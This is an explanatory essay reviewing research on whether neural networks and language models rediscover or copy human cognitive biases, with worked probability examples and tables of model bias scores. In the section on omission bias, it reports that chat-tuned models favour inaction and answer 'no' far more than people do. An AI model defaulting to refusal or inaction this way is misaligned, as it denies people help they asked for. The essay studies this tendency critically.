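In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) propose that the mind learns to go directly from questions to answers, as a small neural network would, instead of applying Bayes' rule each time. Training brings the network's answers as close as possible, on average, to the correct probabilities. A small network can't be accurate on every question, so it becomes most accurate on the ones that come up most often in training.

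Suppose such a network learns in a clinic that uses the same test as in the Harvard problem, but where half of all patients have the disease. The chance that a patient with a positive result is ill is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95%.

The base rate never changes in this clinic, so the network can ignore it without making mistakes. On the Harvard problem, where the disease is rare, it will still answer 95%. Many of the Harvard group gave the same answer, though they may have reached it another way, such as by subtracting 5% from 100%. A network trained where base rates varied widely but tests were nearly useless would learn the opposite habit, relying on the base rate and under-reacting to a good test.

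Dasgupta and colleagues tested this idea on people and could make them under-react to either the base rate or the evidence by changing the mix of questions. People make errors because their capacity is limited, and their past experience determines the direction of those errors.

A bigger network would help if it trained on many combinations of base rates and tests, because it could learn the full rule, which a small network could only approximate. If it trained only on cases from the first clinic, its size would make little difference, because its training data wouldn't show what happens when the base rate changes.

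### Learning more from good news than from bad

People who choose repeatedly between slot machines appear to learn more from wins than from losses. Psychologists measure this by fitting a formula to their choices. Let *V* be the payout a player currently expects from a machine, and *r* the payout the player then receives. After each play,

new *V* = *V* + *α*₊(*r* − *V*) if the payout was better than expected,

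new *V* = *V* + *α*₋(*r* − *V*) if it was worse.

The learning rates *α*₊ and *α*₋ are between 0 and 1, and they are equal for someone who treats good and bad surprises alike. In another part of the formula, the player usually chooses the machine with the higher expected payout. Researchers then search for the learning rates that make the player's actual choices most probable.

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 1.3, a 2023 language model from the AI company Anthropic, on this kind of task. The model "visited" four casinos 24 times each. Every casino had two machines, each with a 25% or 75% chance of paying 50 cents and otherwise paying nothing. Each prompt listed all the earlier results, so the model could learn from them without any change to its weights. Its average shortfall, compared with always choosing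 the better machine, fell from 9 cents on its first visit to a casino to 5 cents on its last.

The fitted learning rates were 0.87 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 for worse ones. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and the player starts by expecting 0.5, one win raises the expectation to 0.935, and it then takes six losses in a row to bring it back below 0.5. People showed the same asymmetry in an earlier experiment, but it was weaker.

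Two variations made the resemblance to people closer. When the prompt also stated what the other machine would have paid, Claude seemed to learn more from that machine's losses than from its wins, the reverse of the pattern for the machine it chose. Together, these patterns amount to confirmation bias, because results that support the choice have more influence than results that count against it. In the other variation, some of the results came from plays by "someone else". Claude's fitted learning rates for its own choices were 0.35 for wins and 0.08 for losses, but a single rate was enough to fit how it learned from the other player's results. Experiments with people had found both effects.

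Claude could have picked up these habits from human writing, so Schubert and colleagues trained new networks from scratch, with the same general design as language models but no text. In each training episode, every slot machine had a new chance of winning, with all values from 0 to 100% equally likely. The only feedback was the total reward. After training, the researchers fixed the weights and tested the networks on the same three tasks. The networks earned more than either people or Claude, and the fitted formulas showed all three patterns again.

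Nobody had given these networks human examples or penalised them for complexity. If the networks earn the most and learn more from good news than from bad, the asymmetry may be a good strategy rather than an error. Schubert and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion for the tasks they studied.

The formula itself shows how a lopsided learner might sometimes benefit. If a machine wins with probability *p*, the expected payout settles, on average, at

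*α*₊*p* ÷ (*α*₊*p* + *α*₋(1 − *p*)).

With rates of 0.87 and 0.10, a player estimates that a machine that wins 10% of the time wins 49% of the time, and that one that wins 40% of the time wins 85%. Both estimates are far too high, but they differ by 36 percentage points instead of the true 30, which makes the better machine easier to pick out. For machines that win 60% and 90% of the time, the estimates are 93% and 99%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 6. Optimism therefore makes poor machines easier to tell apart and good ones harder, so it can't be the best policy everywhere. Schubert and colleagues leave open whether language models would drop it in tasks where it reduces their winnings.

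### Is the asymmetry in the learning or in the formula?

The learning rates come from fitting a formula to the networks' choices, not from observing their predictions for each machine. If the formula leaves out something that affects those choices, the fit can attribute its effects to the wrong cause.

There is a particular reason to suspect this with the reward-trained networks. In their training, all chances of winning were equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, the best estimate for a machine with *s* wins in *n* plays is then

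(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2),

and the next result moves that estimate by 1/(*n* + 3) of the prediction error, whether the result is a win or a loss. A learner with the most accurate possible beliefs would therefore show no asymmetry at all. Its learning rate would fall with experience, however, from 1/3 on the first play to 1/13 on the eleventh.

The fitted formula cannot represent a falling learning rate. Suppose this ideal learner has seen a machine win eight times out of ten, and estimates a 75% chance of winning on it and a 50% chance on the other machine. Two losses in a row lower the first estimate only to 64%, so the learner sensibly stays. A formula with a constant rate of 1/3, which was right for the first play, would lower the estimate to 33% and predict a switch. The easiest way to make the formula match the learner's choices may be to lower the rate for losses and leave the rate for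 wins high. The fit would then make the learner look optimistic, even though it had treated wins and losses alike.

Habit could have a similar effect. A player who tends to repeat the last choice will often stay with a machine after a loss and ignore a win on the other machine. A formula with no term for habit can fit both behaviors only by giving those outcomes little influence. Someone else's plays create no habit in the player, so the asymmetry would disappear there too. A tendency to repeat choices could therefore explain all three findings shared by people, Claude and the networks. The formulas that Schubert and colleagues compared included neither habit nor a falling learning rate.

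Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process may be producing the pattern, but add that experiments with people haven't yet supported the rival explanations. This argument supports the result better in people than in the networks. The networks' training method tends to produce nearly ideal learners, and an ideal learner in this task does not hold optimistic beliefs. But training rewarded the networks only for their choices, so they may never have formed accurate beliefs.

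Researchers could simulate a player with equal learning rates and a strong habit, fit the usual formula to its choices, and see whether a false asymmetry appears. They could also extend the formula to allow for habit and for learning that slows over time, then check whether the two learning rates still differ. Or they could ask players, including language models, how likely each machine is to pay, and compare the answers with the fitted values. Ger and colleagues developed a more general check that uses a flexible neural network to help distinguish noisy choices from choices that a formula describes badly.

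Until someone runs such tests, the evidence shows only that people, Claude 1.3 and networks trained on reward alone make choices that the same lopsided formula describes well. As in ball catching, similar behaviour doesn't establish that they share the same process, or that any of them believes good news too readily.

### Rats that ignore what they know

Experiments with rats show more clearly where an error comes from. On each trial, a rat hears an ambiguous sound and chooses left or right. For 200 trials, the correct side matches the previous one 80% of the time, and for the next 200 it matches only 20% of the time. A rat that notices this pattern can guess better when the sound is unclear.

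Rats use the pattern after a correct choice but stop using it for one trial after a mistake, which wastes information. With only two sides, a rat that chose the right-hand side and got no reward can infer that the left was correct. If the correct side has been repeating, the left is also more likely to be correct on the next trial.

In *RNNs develop history biases in an expectation-guided two-alternative forced choice task* (2019), Molano-Mazon, Yang and colleagues trained 217 small recurrent networks on a task with two choices, where a pattern across trials helped predict the correct one. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, so it can keep track of such a pattern. Early in training, every network ignored the pattern after a mistake, as rats do. About half later learned to use it after mistakes too, and they performed better as a result. Larger networks were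 more likely to learn this. The researchers suggested that rats may lack the computing capacity or the time to find the better strategy.

The later paper, *Recurrent networks endowed with structural priors explain suboptimal animal behavior* (Molano-Mazón, Shao and colleagues, 2023), supports a different cause. It reports that networks trained only on the rats' task learned to use the pattern after both correct choices and mistakes, and outperformed the rats. Networks trained first on a task with more than two options, and then on the rats' task, ignored the pattern after mistakes.

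This makes sense because a mistake is less informative when there are more options. If an animal searches one of five places and finds nothing, four remain, and knowing that food tends to stay in the same place doesn't help it choose among them. If it finds food, it knows exactly where to look next. Ignoring the pattern after a failure therefore loses very little, and becomes an error only when an experimenter reduces the options to two.

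Networks without the earlier training could learn the better strategy, which helps show that the pre-trained networks' behavior was an adaptation to their experience rather than a limitation. Molano-Mazón and colleagues also examined activity inside the pre-trained networks and found that they still represented the pattern accurately after a mistake, although it didn't affect their decision. If the networks had been unable to track the pattern, that representation should have been missing or blurred. Rats seem to retain the information too, since they use the pattern again after their next correct choice.

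This doesn't prove that rats have the flaw for the same reason. The researchers chose the many-option task as a plausible stand-in for nature, and nobody measured how informative failures were for the ancestors of laboratory rats. The 2019 result also still stands, so a small network and an experienced one can make the same mistake. If limited capacity causes the mistake, a larger network given the same training should make it less often. If earlier experience causes it, the mistake should depend on how many options that experience included, and a larger network could still make it.

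*Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* (2025) first trained recurrent networks on versions of a task in which mice judge the timing of smells. Networks with well-organised early training could adapt their strategy to new cases, while those with poorly organised training settled on one rigid solution. When mice were then given matching sequences of training, those with well-organised early experience also coped better with new cases. The study concerns flexibility rather than a standard cognitive bias, but it shows that early training can change an animal's strategy in a direction predicted by network results.

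### What has to match

Two learners can solve the same task in different ways. *Exploring strategy differences between humans and monkeys with recurrent neural networks* describes memory tasks that both people and monkeys performed well, but their mistakes showed that they used different methods. Monkeys seemed to rely on how recently they had seen an item, while people kept the particular target in mind. Language, understanding of the rules or memory capacity may explain the difference. If two primates can differ this much, a machine that gets the same score as a person may be even less similar.

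The machine's constraints also have to match a person's. The simulated fielder ran like a person because it had a similarly narrow field of view and was similarly slow at running backwards. A robot with cameras on all sides could sprint towards the landing point without losing sight of the ball, so it would have less reason to follow the human patterns. In the experiments with cues, the network kept using human-like rules only while the researchers limited its description length.

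The third requirement is a similar training environment, because the environment determines which mistakes go uncorrected. The rat experiments show this for a pattern of rewards, and the work on base rates shows it for probability judgments. A machine can therefore have a human-like bias without human limits if it learned in a world where the bias did no harm. It can also have biases that no person has if its training left out something every person experiences.

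Even when a machine makes a human-like mistake, we may not be able to tell from the mistake which of these conditions produced it. *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction* suggests several ways to make a nearly ideal network err as people do, including stopping its training early, shrinking it and adding noise to its activity. More training might fix the network that was stopped early, but not the smaller or noisier ones.

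In most of these studies, researchers also arranged the match themselves, by giving the fielder human legs, penalizing the networks for complexity, or choosing an earlier task that would explain the rats' behavior. This is a sound way to learn why people and animals behave as they do, but it gives little evidence of how often machines built for other purposes will end up with the same shortcuts. The slot-machine networks are the main exception, because they had only a task and a reward, but they are also the case where it is least clear that the bias is real.

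## Where do language models get their human-like biases?

Unlike the slot-machine networks, which had nobody to copy, a language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so copying is the obvious explanation when it makes the same mistakes as people. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CogBias* that biased reasoning pervades such text. That text also includes the psychology literature, which describes the Linda problem and the answer most people give. Models can also pick up human habits from later training on sample answers and people's ratings.

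A language model's mistake is evidence that it rediscovered a human shortcut only if the mistake is more likely under rediscovery than under copying from people. We would expect most of the classic biases either way, so finding them in a language model is weak evidence for either explanation.

Experiments on the stages of training can narrow down where a bias comes from. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and in instruction tuning, it learns from sample answers to respond helpfully. But even a bias that clearly comes from pretraining may not be copied from human writing. Predicting text is hard for a network of limited size, and the network may find its own shortcuts while learning to do it.

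### Problems the model has already read

In *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2024) gave a language model the Linda problem with the name changed, and it never made the conjunction error in 100 trials. They used a separate copy of the model to invent women with an occupation and an interest, and to write a short paragraph about each interest. They told the test model that the woman had written the paragraph, and asked whether she was more likely to have the occupation, or both the occupation and the interest. It chose both in 73% of trials. When they asked which kind of person was more likely to have written the paragraph, the error rate was 96%.

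The model had apparently learned the answer to a famous problem but not how to apply the rule to other problems. Researchers call this contamination, when the test or something very like it was in the training text. Contamination can hide a bias, as it seems to have done here, but it can also make a model look biased when it is repeating the wrong answer that textbooks attribute to people.

Gigerenzer's objection to the Linda problem applies to the new versions too. A person asked who is more likely to have written a loving paragraph about orchids, an accountant or an accountant who grows orchids, may reasonably think the question is which description fits better. When Mukherjee and Chang reminded the model that everyone in the narrower group also belongs to the broader one, it switched to the correct answer.

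### Before and after instruction tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared pretrained models with their tuned versions. One of the biases they tested was the certainty effect, which Kahneman and Tversky had demonstrated with a pair of choices:

- $3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of $4,000.
- A 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000.

The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four. If getting nothing has a value of zero, then

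*u*(3,000) > 0.8 *u*(4,000) exactly when 0.25 *u*(3,000) > 0.2 *u*(4,000).

Anyone who maximises expected utility and takes the $3,000 in one case should therefore take it in the other. But many people take it only when it is certain. The bias score is the share of answers choosing the $3,000 when it is certain, minus the share choosing it when it isn't. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the strongest possible human-like bias. The researchers scored belief bias similarly, by comparing arguments about real things with arguments about made-up words.

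| Bias | GPT-3, before and after | T5, before and after | Mistral, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00, 0.67 | 0.09, 0.17 | 0.03, 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00, 0.21 | −0.03, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04, 0.65 | 0.03, 0.39 | 0.05, 0.31 |

Tuning seems to have created the biases, but a model can't show a bias in a task it can't do. For example, a model that calls arguments valid at random gets a belief-bias score of about zero. In the GPT-3 family, bias scores on the logic task rose with accuracy. On another task, untuned GPT-3 nearly always picked the last option.

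Mistral gives a more direct reason for doubt, because the untuned model already had the bias and the ordinary test missed it. When the researchers added a few unrelated choices to the prompt to show it the format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. The other untuned models still scored low with examples in the prompt, so a missed bias can't explain all the results in the table.

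### Swapping the tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning by swapping the tuning data between two pretrained models, OLMo and T5. One dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with an assistant, and the other, Flan, covers more than a thousand language tasks. They tuned each model on each dataset three times, changing only the random numbers used in training, and measured 32 biases in the 12 resulting models.

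If each model's 32 scores represent a point in space, similar models sit close together. Models that shared a pretrained base were on average 11% closer to one another than to models with the other base, while sharing tuning data made models only 4% closer. On a standard measure of how clearly groups separate, where 1 is perfect, grouping by base scored 0.104, grouping by tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014.

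Pretraining therefore mattered more, but neither stage accounted for most of the differences. Chance had a large effect on some biases. Three runs of OLMo on the same data gave scores of −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are.

Belief bias on valid arguments gave a cleaner result. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Pretrained model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
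|---|---|---|
| OLMo | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The direction of the bias depended on the base model and hardly at all on the tuning data. But OLMo, which was also trained on human text, had the opposite bias to humans, so such training evidently doesn't guarantee human-like biases.

OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so "pretraining" here covers everything about the base model, not only its training text. To save computation, the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, which may understate how much effect tuning can have. But they found the same grouping among fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

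These results are compatible with the earlier before-and-after comparison. If all instruction tuning raised a bias by the same amount, comparing the models in the swap experiment would not have revealed the increase. Both tuning sets also consisted of sample answers, so the experiment didn't test tuning on people's ratings.

### Doing nothing and saying no

Tuning for chatbot use is the most likely source of the omission bias reported in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025), by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder. Omission bias is the tendency, common in people, to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. The study gave 22 dilemmas to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and to 285 Americans, and the models showed the bias more strongly. When helping others required a change, such as quitting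 a job, both groups chose to help about half the time. When helping meant carrying on as before, people still chose it about half the time, but the models did so in 99.25% of cases, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. When asked whether it was wrong to do something, and then whether it was wrong not to, people showed an average yes–no gap of 4.6 percentage points, while the models showed average gaps of between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

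To find the cause, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of the Llama 3.1 model. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. The pretrained model might have looked unbiased only because it answered erratically, but this is less of a worry for Centaur, which was trained to answer experimenters' questions.

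Centaur is the most informative of the three because training on what people actually did in experiments didn't produce the exaggerated preference for inaction, while training on what a company and its users wanted from a chatbot did. Raters may have preferred cautious advice, in which case the model learned what answers they liked, which can differ from how they would act themselves. However, this evidence comes from one family of models.

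The tendency to say "no" to moral dilemmas is neither inherited nor rediscovered in the usual sense, because people hardly have it and it doesn't help resolve a dilemma. It may not even be a moral judgment. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models while separately varying the answer word, the order of the options, and whether the question asked about approving or opposing. On a scale from −1 (always towards "no") to 1 (always towards "yes"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when it answered without reasoning first. The answer word accounted for −0.70 and the order of the options for −0.21. When neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", the model had almost no tendency to reject what the question proposed.

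GPT-5.6-Luna showed the opposite pattern, scoring only −0.08 on the yes–no test but leaning by 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed when the labels were neutral. All of these effects were small in Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting.

A preference for the word "no" can also affect other tests of omission bias. For *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 pairs of dilemmas, including one about a badly injured deer. In one version, a friend will put the deer down only if asked, and the question is whether to ask. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" and then "no". Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias, because the person chooses not to intervene in either case, even though the outcomes are opposite. They found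 this in 17.9% of pairs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.9% for Grok 4.3. But a model that favors the word "no" would give the same answers, and Huang found that Sonnet 4.5 does favor it, so its rate may overstate its preference for inaction. Both models' rates also come from dilemmas selected because they divide opinion, which produce two "no" answers about twice as often as randomly selected ones.

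### Believable conclusions

Belief bias is the best case for a human-like error that models didn't simply copy from people. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) gives this example: every student reads, and some readers write essays, so some students must write essays. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the readers who write essays might all be non-students. People are much less likely to accept the same argument when it concludes that some students are professors. In one classic experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

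Lampinen and colleagues wrote new logic problems, so that the models would not have seen them in training, and gave them to people and to several models of the time, including GPT-3.5. Both groups were more accurate when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were not, and both erred mainly by accepting believable conclusions that didn't follow. Arguments that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models. On a much easier task, such as completing "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", believability had no detectable effect on accuracy in either group.

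The models could have learned this error from people's bad arguments. But relying on prior knowledge is also sensible for anyone whose logic is unreliable. A valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion. Since people mostly argue from premises they think are true, a false conclusion is usually a sign of a mistake in the premises or the logic.

A believable conclusion can be informative in the same way. Suppose a reasoner's check of an argument is right 80% of the time, and 90% of the arguments with believable conclusions that it has met were valid. If the check comes out as "invalid", the chance that the argument is valid after all is

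(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%.

The reasoner should accept the argument even though it failed the reasoner's own check. If the check were right 99% of the time, the chance that the argument is valid would be about 8%, and the reasoner should trust the check. In the experiments, believable conclusions are no more likely to be valid than unbelievable ones, so the habit of favoring believable conclusions, which normally helps, causes errors.

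If this explanation is right, belief should affect judgments most when the logic is hard, as Lampinen and colleagues found, and its effect should fade as reasoning becomes reliable. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) compared models' immediate answers with their answers after written reasoning. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, judged arguments correctly.

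| Argument | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 97% | 95% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 91% | 99% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 97% | 100% |

The average advantage when belief and logic agreed fell from 21 percentage points to about 1. Today's leading models are much better at logic than this one, so they should handle simple arguments of this kind with little trouble when they reason first.

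The immediate answers also differ from the human pattern. Belief had a large effect on how Qwen3-14B judged valid arguments and a small effect on how it judged invalid ones, while people mainly go wrong by accepting invalid arguments whose conclusions they believe. We would expect a faithful copy to make the same errors as people. The two studies used different problems, so this is only modest evidence against copying.

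Bertolazzi and colleagues also subtracted a model's average internal activity when it answered "invalid" from its average when it answered "valid", and did the same for "false" and "true". The two differences were similar, and models in which they were more similar showed more belief bias. Adding the difference for "true" to a model's activity could make it call an invalid argument valid. So the models partly confuse truth with validity, but either copying or a useful habit could have produced that confusion.

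### Tools or absorbed habits?

Mukherjee and Chang propose a distinction that sounds like the one between rediscovered and inherited shortcuts. In instrumental use, an AI switches to a heuristic when full analysis would take too many resources. In mimetic absorption, it has picked up the heuristic from human data and uses it whether or not it saves resources. They class the conjunction errors as mimetic. Their example of instrumental use is a game in which the model had to reason repeatedly about what other players would guess. It did the full calculation when the load was light and switched abruptly to a simple rule when the load was heavy.

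The distinction describes when a shortcut appears, but it is a poor guide to where the shortcut came from. People also rely more on shortcuts when a problem is hard, so a model that copied them perfectly would do the same. A shortcut learned from experience can also persist where it no longer helps, as in the networks that behaved like rats. The abrupt change might not be a strategy, because the calculation may have become too long for the model to complete. A better test would raise the reward for accuracy on the same problem and check whether the model calculates for longer.

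### How to tell inherited from rediscovered

The easiest test is to give a model unfamiliar problems. This can rule out memorised answers but not copied habits, since a model that has learned to judge by resemblance will do so on new problems too. A more informative test would use rewards to train a model in an artificial world where the human shortcut fails because believable conclusions usually come from bad arguments. If the model had found its shortcut by learning what works, it should become less likely to accept believable conclusions. A model that had copied the shortcut could also unlearn it this way, so researchers would need to compare the results with those of a model that had never been trained on human arguments.

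A second test varies the penalty for long reasoning, for example by deducting points for each word the model writes. A shortcut that saves computation should become more common as the penalty rises and less common as the stakes rise. Belief bias fits part of this prediction, since it shrinks when models write out their reasoning. But written reasoning also resembles careful human writing, which contains fewer mistakes, so a bias copied from human text could shrink in the same way.

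Researchers also have to separate the amount of reasoning from its content. Lee and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step reduced the average rate of double "no" answers. Asking them to answer, argue the opposite and then answer again increased the rate, even though this also gave them more room to reason, so too little computation is unlikely to be the whole cause of the double "no" answers. Step-by-step reasoning also produced more double "yes" answers, so a fall in one bias can partly reflect a rise in its opposite.

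The most decisive test would be to train two models on text that is identical except that a particular human error has been corrected in one copy. An inherited bias should appear only in the model trained on the uncorrected copy, while a rediscovered one should appear in both. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky considered pretraining the same model on different text but judged it too expensive. Correcting the text would also be hard. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that developers can reduce a social bias by balancing the data, but that cognitive biases pervade language itself.

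Small models trained on artificial text would avoid both problems. Like the networks trained on reward alone, they would have no human mistakes to imitate, but they would still learn from language. To test for belief bias, researchers could train a model on text containing only true statements and valid proofs. If the model still accepted bad arguments for believable conclusions, it couldn't have copied the mistake from people.

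## Do biases shrink as language models become more capable?

Some human-like errors became more common as language models improved, partly because a model has to understand a problem before the problem can mislead it. These errors only later became rare.

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave 12 classic psychology problems to GPT-3, then one of the largest language models. It got six right. On the other six, including the Linda problem, it made the mistake people usually make. It also showed three of six biases, including the certainty effect, that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people's choices between gambles. But small changes to the problems led to answers people would be unlikely to give. In one problem, 85% of a city's cabs are green and the other 15% are blue. When Binz and Schulz asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black,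 GPT-3 answered 20%.

### Errors that rose and then fell

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) tested ten OpenAI models on 150 new versions of puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is how long it took to fill half the cave. Many people halve the time and answer 30 days. The right answer is 59, because the colony doubles on the last day.

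| Who answered | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage (small) | Under 5% | 15% |
| GPT-3 curie (medium) | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 (large) | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |
| People | 55% | 38% |

The smaller models' correct answers were mostly luck. Some of the puzzles can be solved by repeating the number that appears most often, and these models tended to do that anyway. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) likewise found that most wrong answers from the models it tested were not the usual human mistakes. The largest GPT-3 model could process the puzzles well enough to find the tempting answer, and gave it more often than people did.

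The ChatGPT models usually worked through the puzzles in writing, but that explains only part of the improvement. When Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer without explaining, it still solved 88%. Seven solved examples also raised the accuracy of an older model, GPT-3 davinci-003, from 12% to 92% on puzzles like the one about the bats. The model may have learned another shortcut, since subtracting one from the total solves every puzzle of this type without any understanding of doubling.

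Newer models show signs of the same problem. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight leading models of early 2026, each with and without written reasoning. The models averaged 96% accuracy on 50 textbook probability exercises, but 59% on 20 problems chosen because intuition leads people astray on them. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning did best on those 20, at 84%. Most models solved famous paradoxes almost perfectly, but their performance fell by more than 20% when the researchers retold the paradoxes as different stories.

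One altered problem was based on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it. Switching to the remaining door then wins the car two times in three. In the altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep, and a sheep whose owner would pay a fortune to get it back. The contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it, picking at random if there are two. The sheep behind that door is the ordinary one.

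If the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host had an even chance of doing so. It can't hide the ordinary sheep, which is now in view. All three were equally likely at the start, so the chance that the contestant already has the valuable sheep is

1 ÷ (1 + ½) = 2/3,

and it is better not to switch. Several models recommended switching, which is the famous answer to the original problem. A model that had never read about Monty Hall couldn't have made the mistake in this way, so wider reading can create errors as well as remove them.

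### Beliefs and preferences

These puzzles have right answers, but the answers to questions about what to choose depend more on what the chooser wants. On those questions, the early trend was the opposite. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 questions to 12 models from 2023 and 2024. Ten were belief-based, about what is probable, and six were preference-based, about what to choose given risks, delays and payoffs. The preference-based questions included a version of the 1979 pair of gambles. For each of four model families, they compared a large model with a smaller one of the same generation and with an older one. They asked each question 100 times and recorded which kind of answer was in the majority.

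| Large model | Belief questions answered rationally, out of 10 | Preference questions answered like people, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five belief questions rationally, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two rationally. On preference questions, an answer counts as human-like if most people give it and it conflicts with expected utility theory. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of these questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one.

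The trend for beliefs is stronger than the one for preferences. Newer models and larger models both gave significantly more rational answers to belief questions. Newer models also gave significantly more human-like answers to preference questions, but the increase with size could be due to chance. Six questions is also a small sample.

A forecasting task gave similar results for beliefs. The models saw a chart of a fluctuating quantity and predicted its next value. Suppose that, on average, a fifth of any departure from the quantity's usual level carries over to the next period. If the quantity is now 50 above that level, the best forecast is 10 above. Someone who thinks three fifths carries over will predict 30 above. People tend to overestimate how much carries over, and so did the smaller models, while the larger ones were close to the true figure. But the larger models also overestimated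 it when they had to forecast five periods ahead, or when the researchers told them the type of equation that produced the numbers. That information has no effect on people's forecasts.

### Did human feedback cause the difference?

Bini and colleagues conjecture that larger models answer preference questions more like people partly because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. Raters might favour choices they would make themselves. The researchers suggest that on belief questions, larger models have more data and computing power to find the right answer.

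Their comparison can't test the first conjecture, because the older models had this kind of training too, and the newer models also differed in size, design and training text. There is also some evidence against the conjecture. In the work by Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, once the untuned Mistral model had seen the question format, it showed the certainty effect about as strongly as the tuned version, so training on ratings isn't necessary for at least one of these biases.

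Better imitation would also explain the trend. A larger model predicts human writing more accurately, and on a preference question it may have no calculation to counter what people typically say. One attempt by Bini and colleagues to reduce bias fits this explanation. They gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 findings and told them to avoid those mistakes. On three questions about gambles, rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%. Telling the models to answer as a rational investor worked better, but increased rational answers by only 4.3% on preference questions and 3.3% on belief questions.

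A direct test would be to train some copies of one pretrained model on people's ratings and others only on sample answers, then ask all of them the same preference questions. If human feedback is the cause, only the copies trained on ratings should become more human-like.

### Size has uneven effects

The largest of these surveys, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), covers 45 models and 2.8 million responses. Its 220 scenarios, written with psychologists, test for eight biases. The share of answers that matched the bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest model in the Qwen2.5 family.

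Knipper and colleagues report a 39.5% benefit from having more than 32 billion weights, but they describe this figure in one place as a share of cases and in another as the largest reduction. Results for a single model family are easier to interpret. The table shows the share of biased answers from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

| Bias | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
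| Availability | 36% | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Anchoring | 44% | 42% | 28% | 24% |
| Framing | 70% | 64% | 40% | 44% |
| Representativeness | 57% | 53% | 60% | 60% |
| Average of all eight | 57% | 39% | 31% | 31% |

Availability bias almost disappeared, but the average across biases stopped improving at 32 billion weights. Some of the early improvement may only mean that the models began to understand the questions, because a model that picks answers at random will often pick the biased one.

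Representativeness didn't improve at all, but this may be the fault of the test. In one of the researchers' examples, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist. One is wearing overalls and boots, and the other dress trousers and a shirt. Knipper and colleagues count it as biased to say that the second person is the therapist. But clothes are evidence. Suppose half of electricians and one in a hundred therapists would come in overalls, and everyone else in smart clothes. The odds that the person in overalls is the electrician are then

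(0.5 × 0.99) : (0.01 × 0.5) = 99 : 1.

A model that used Bayes' rule would fail this question, and making it more capable wouldn't change its answer.

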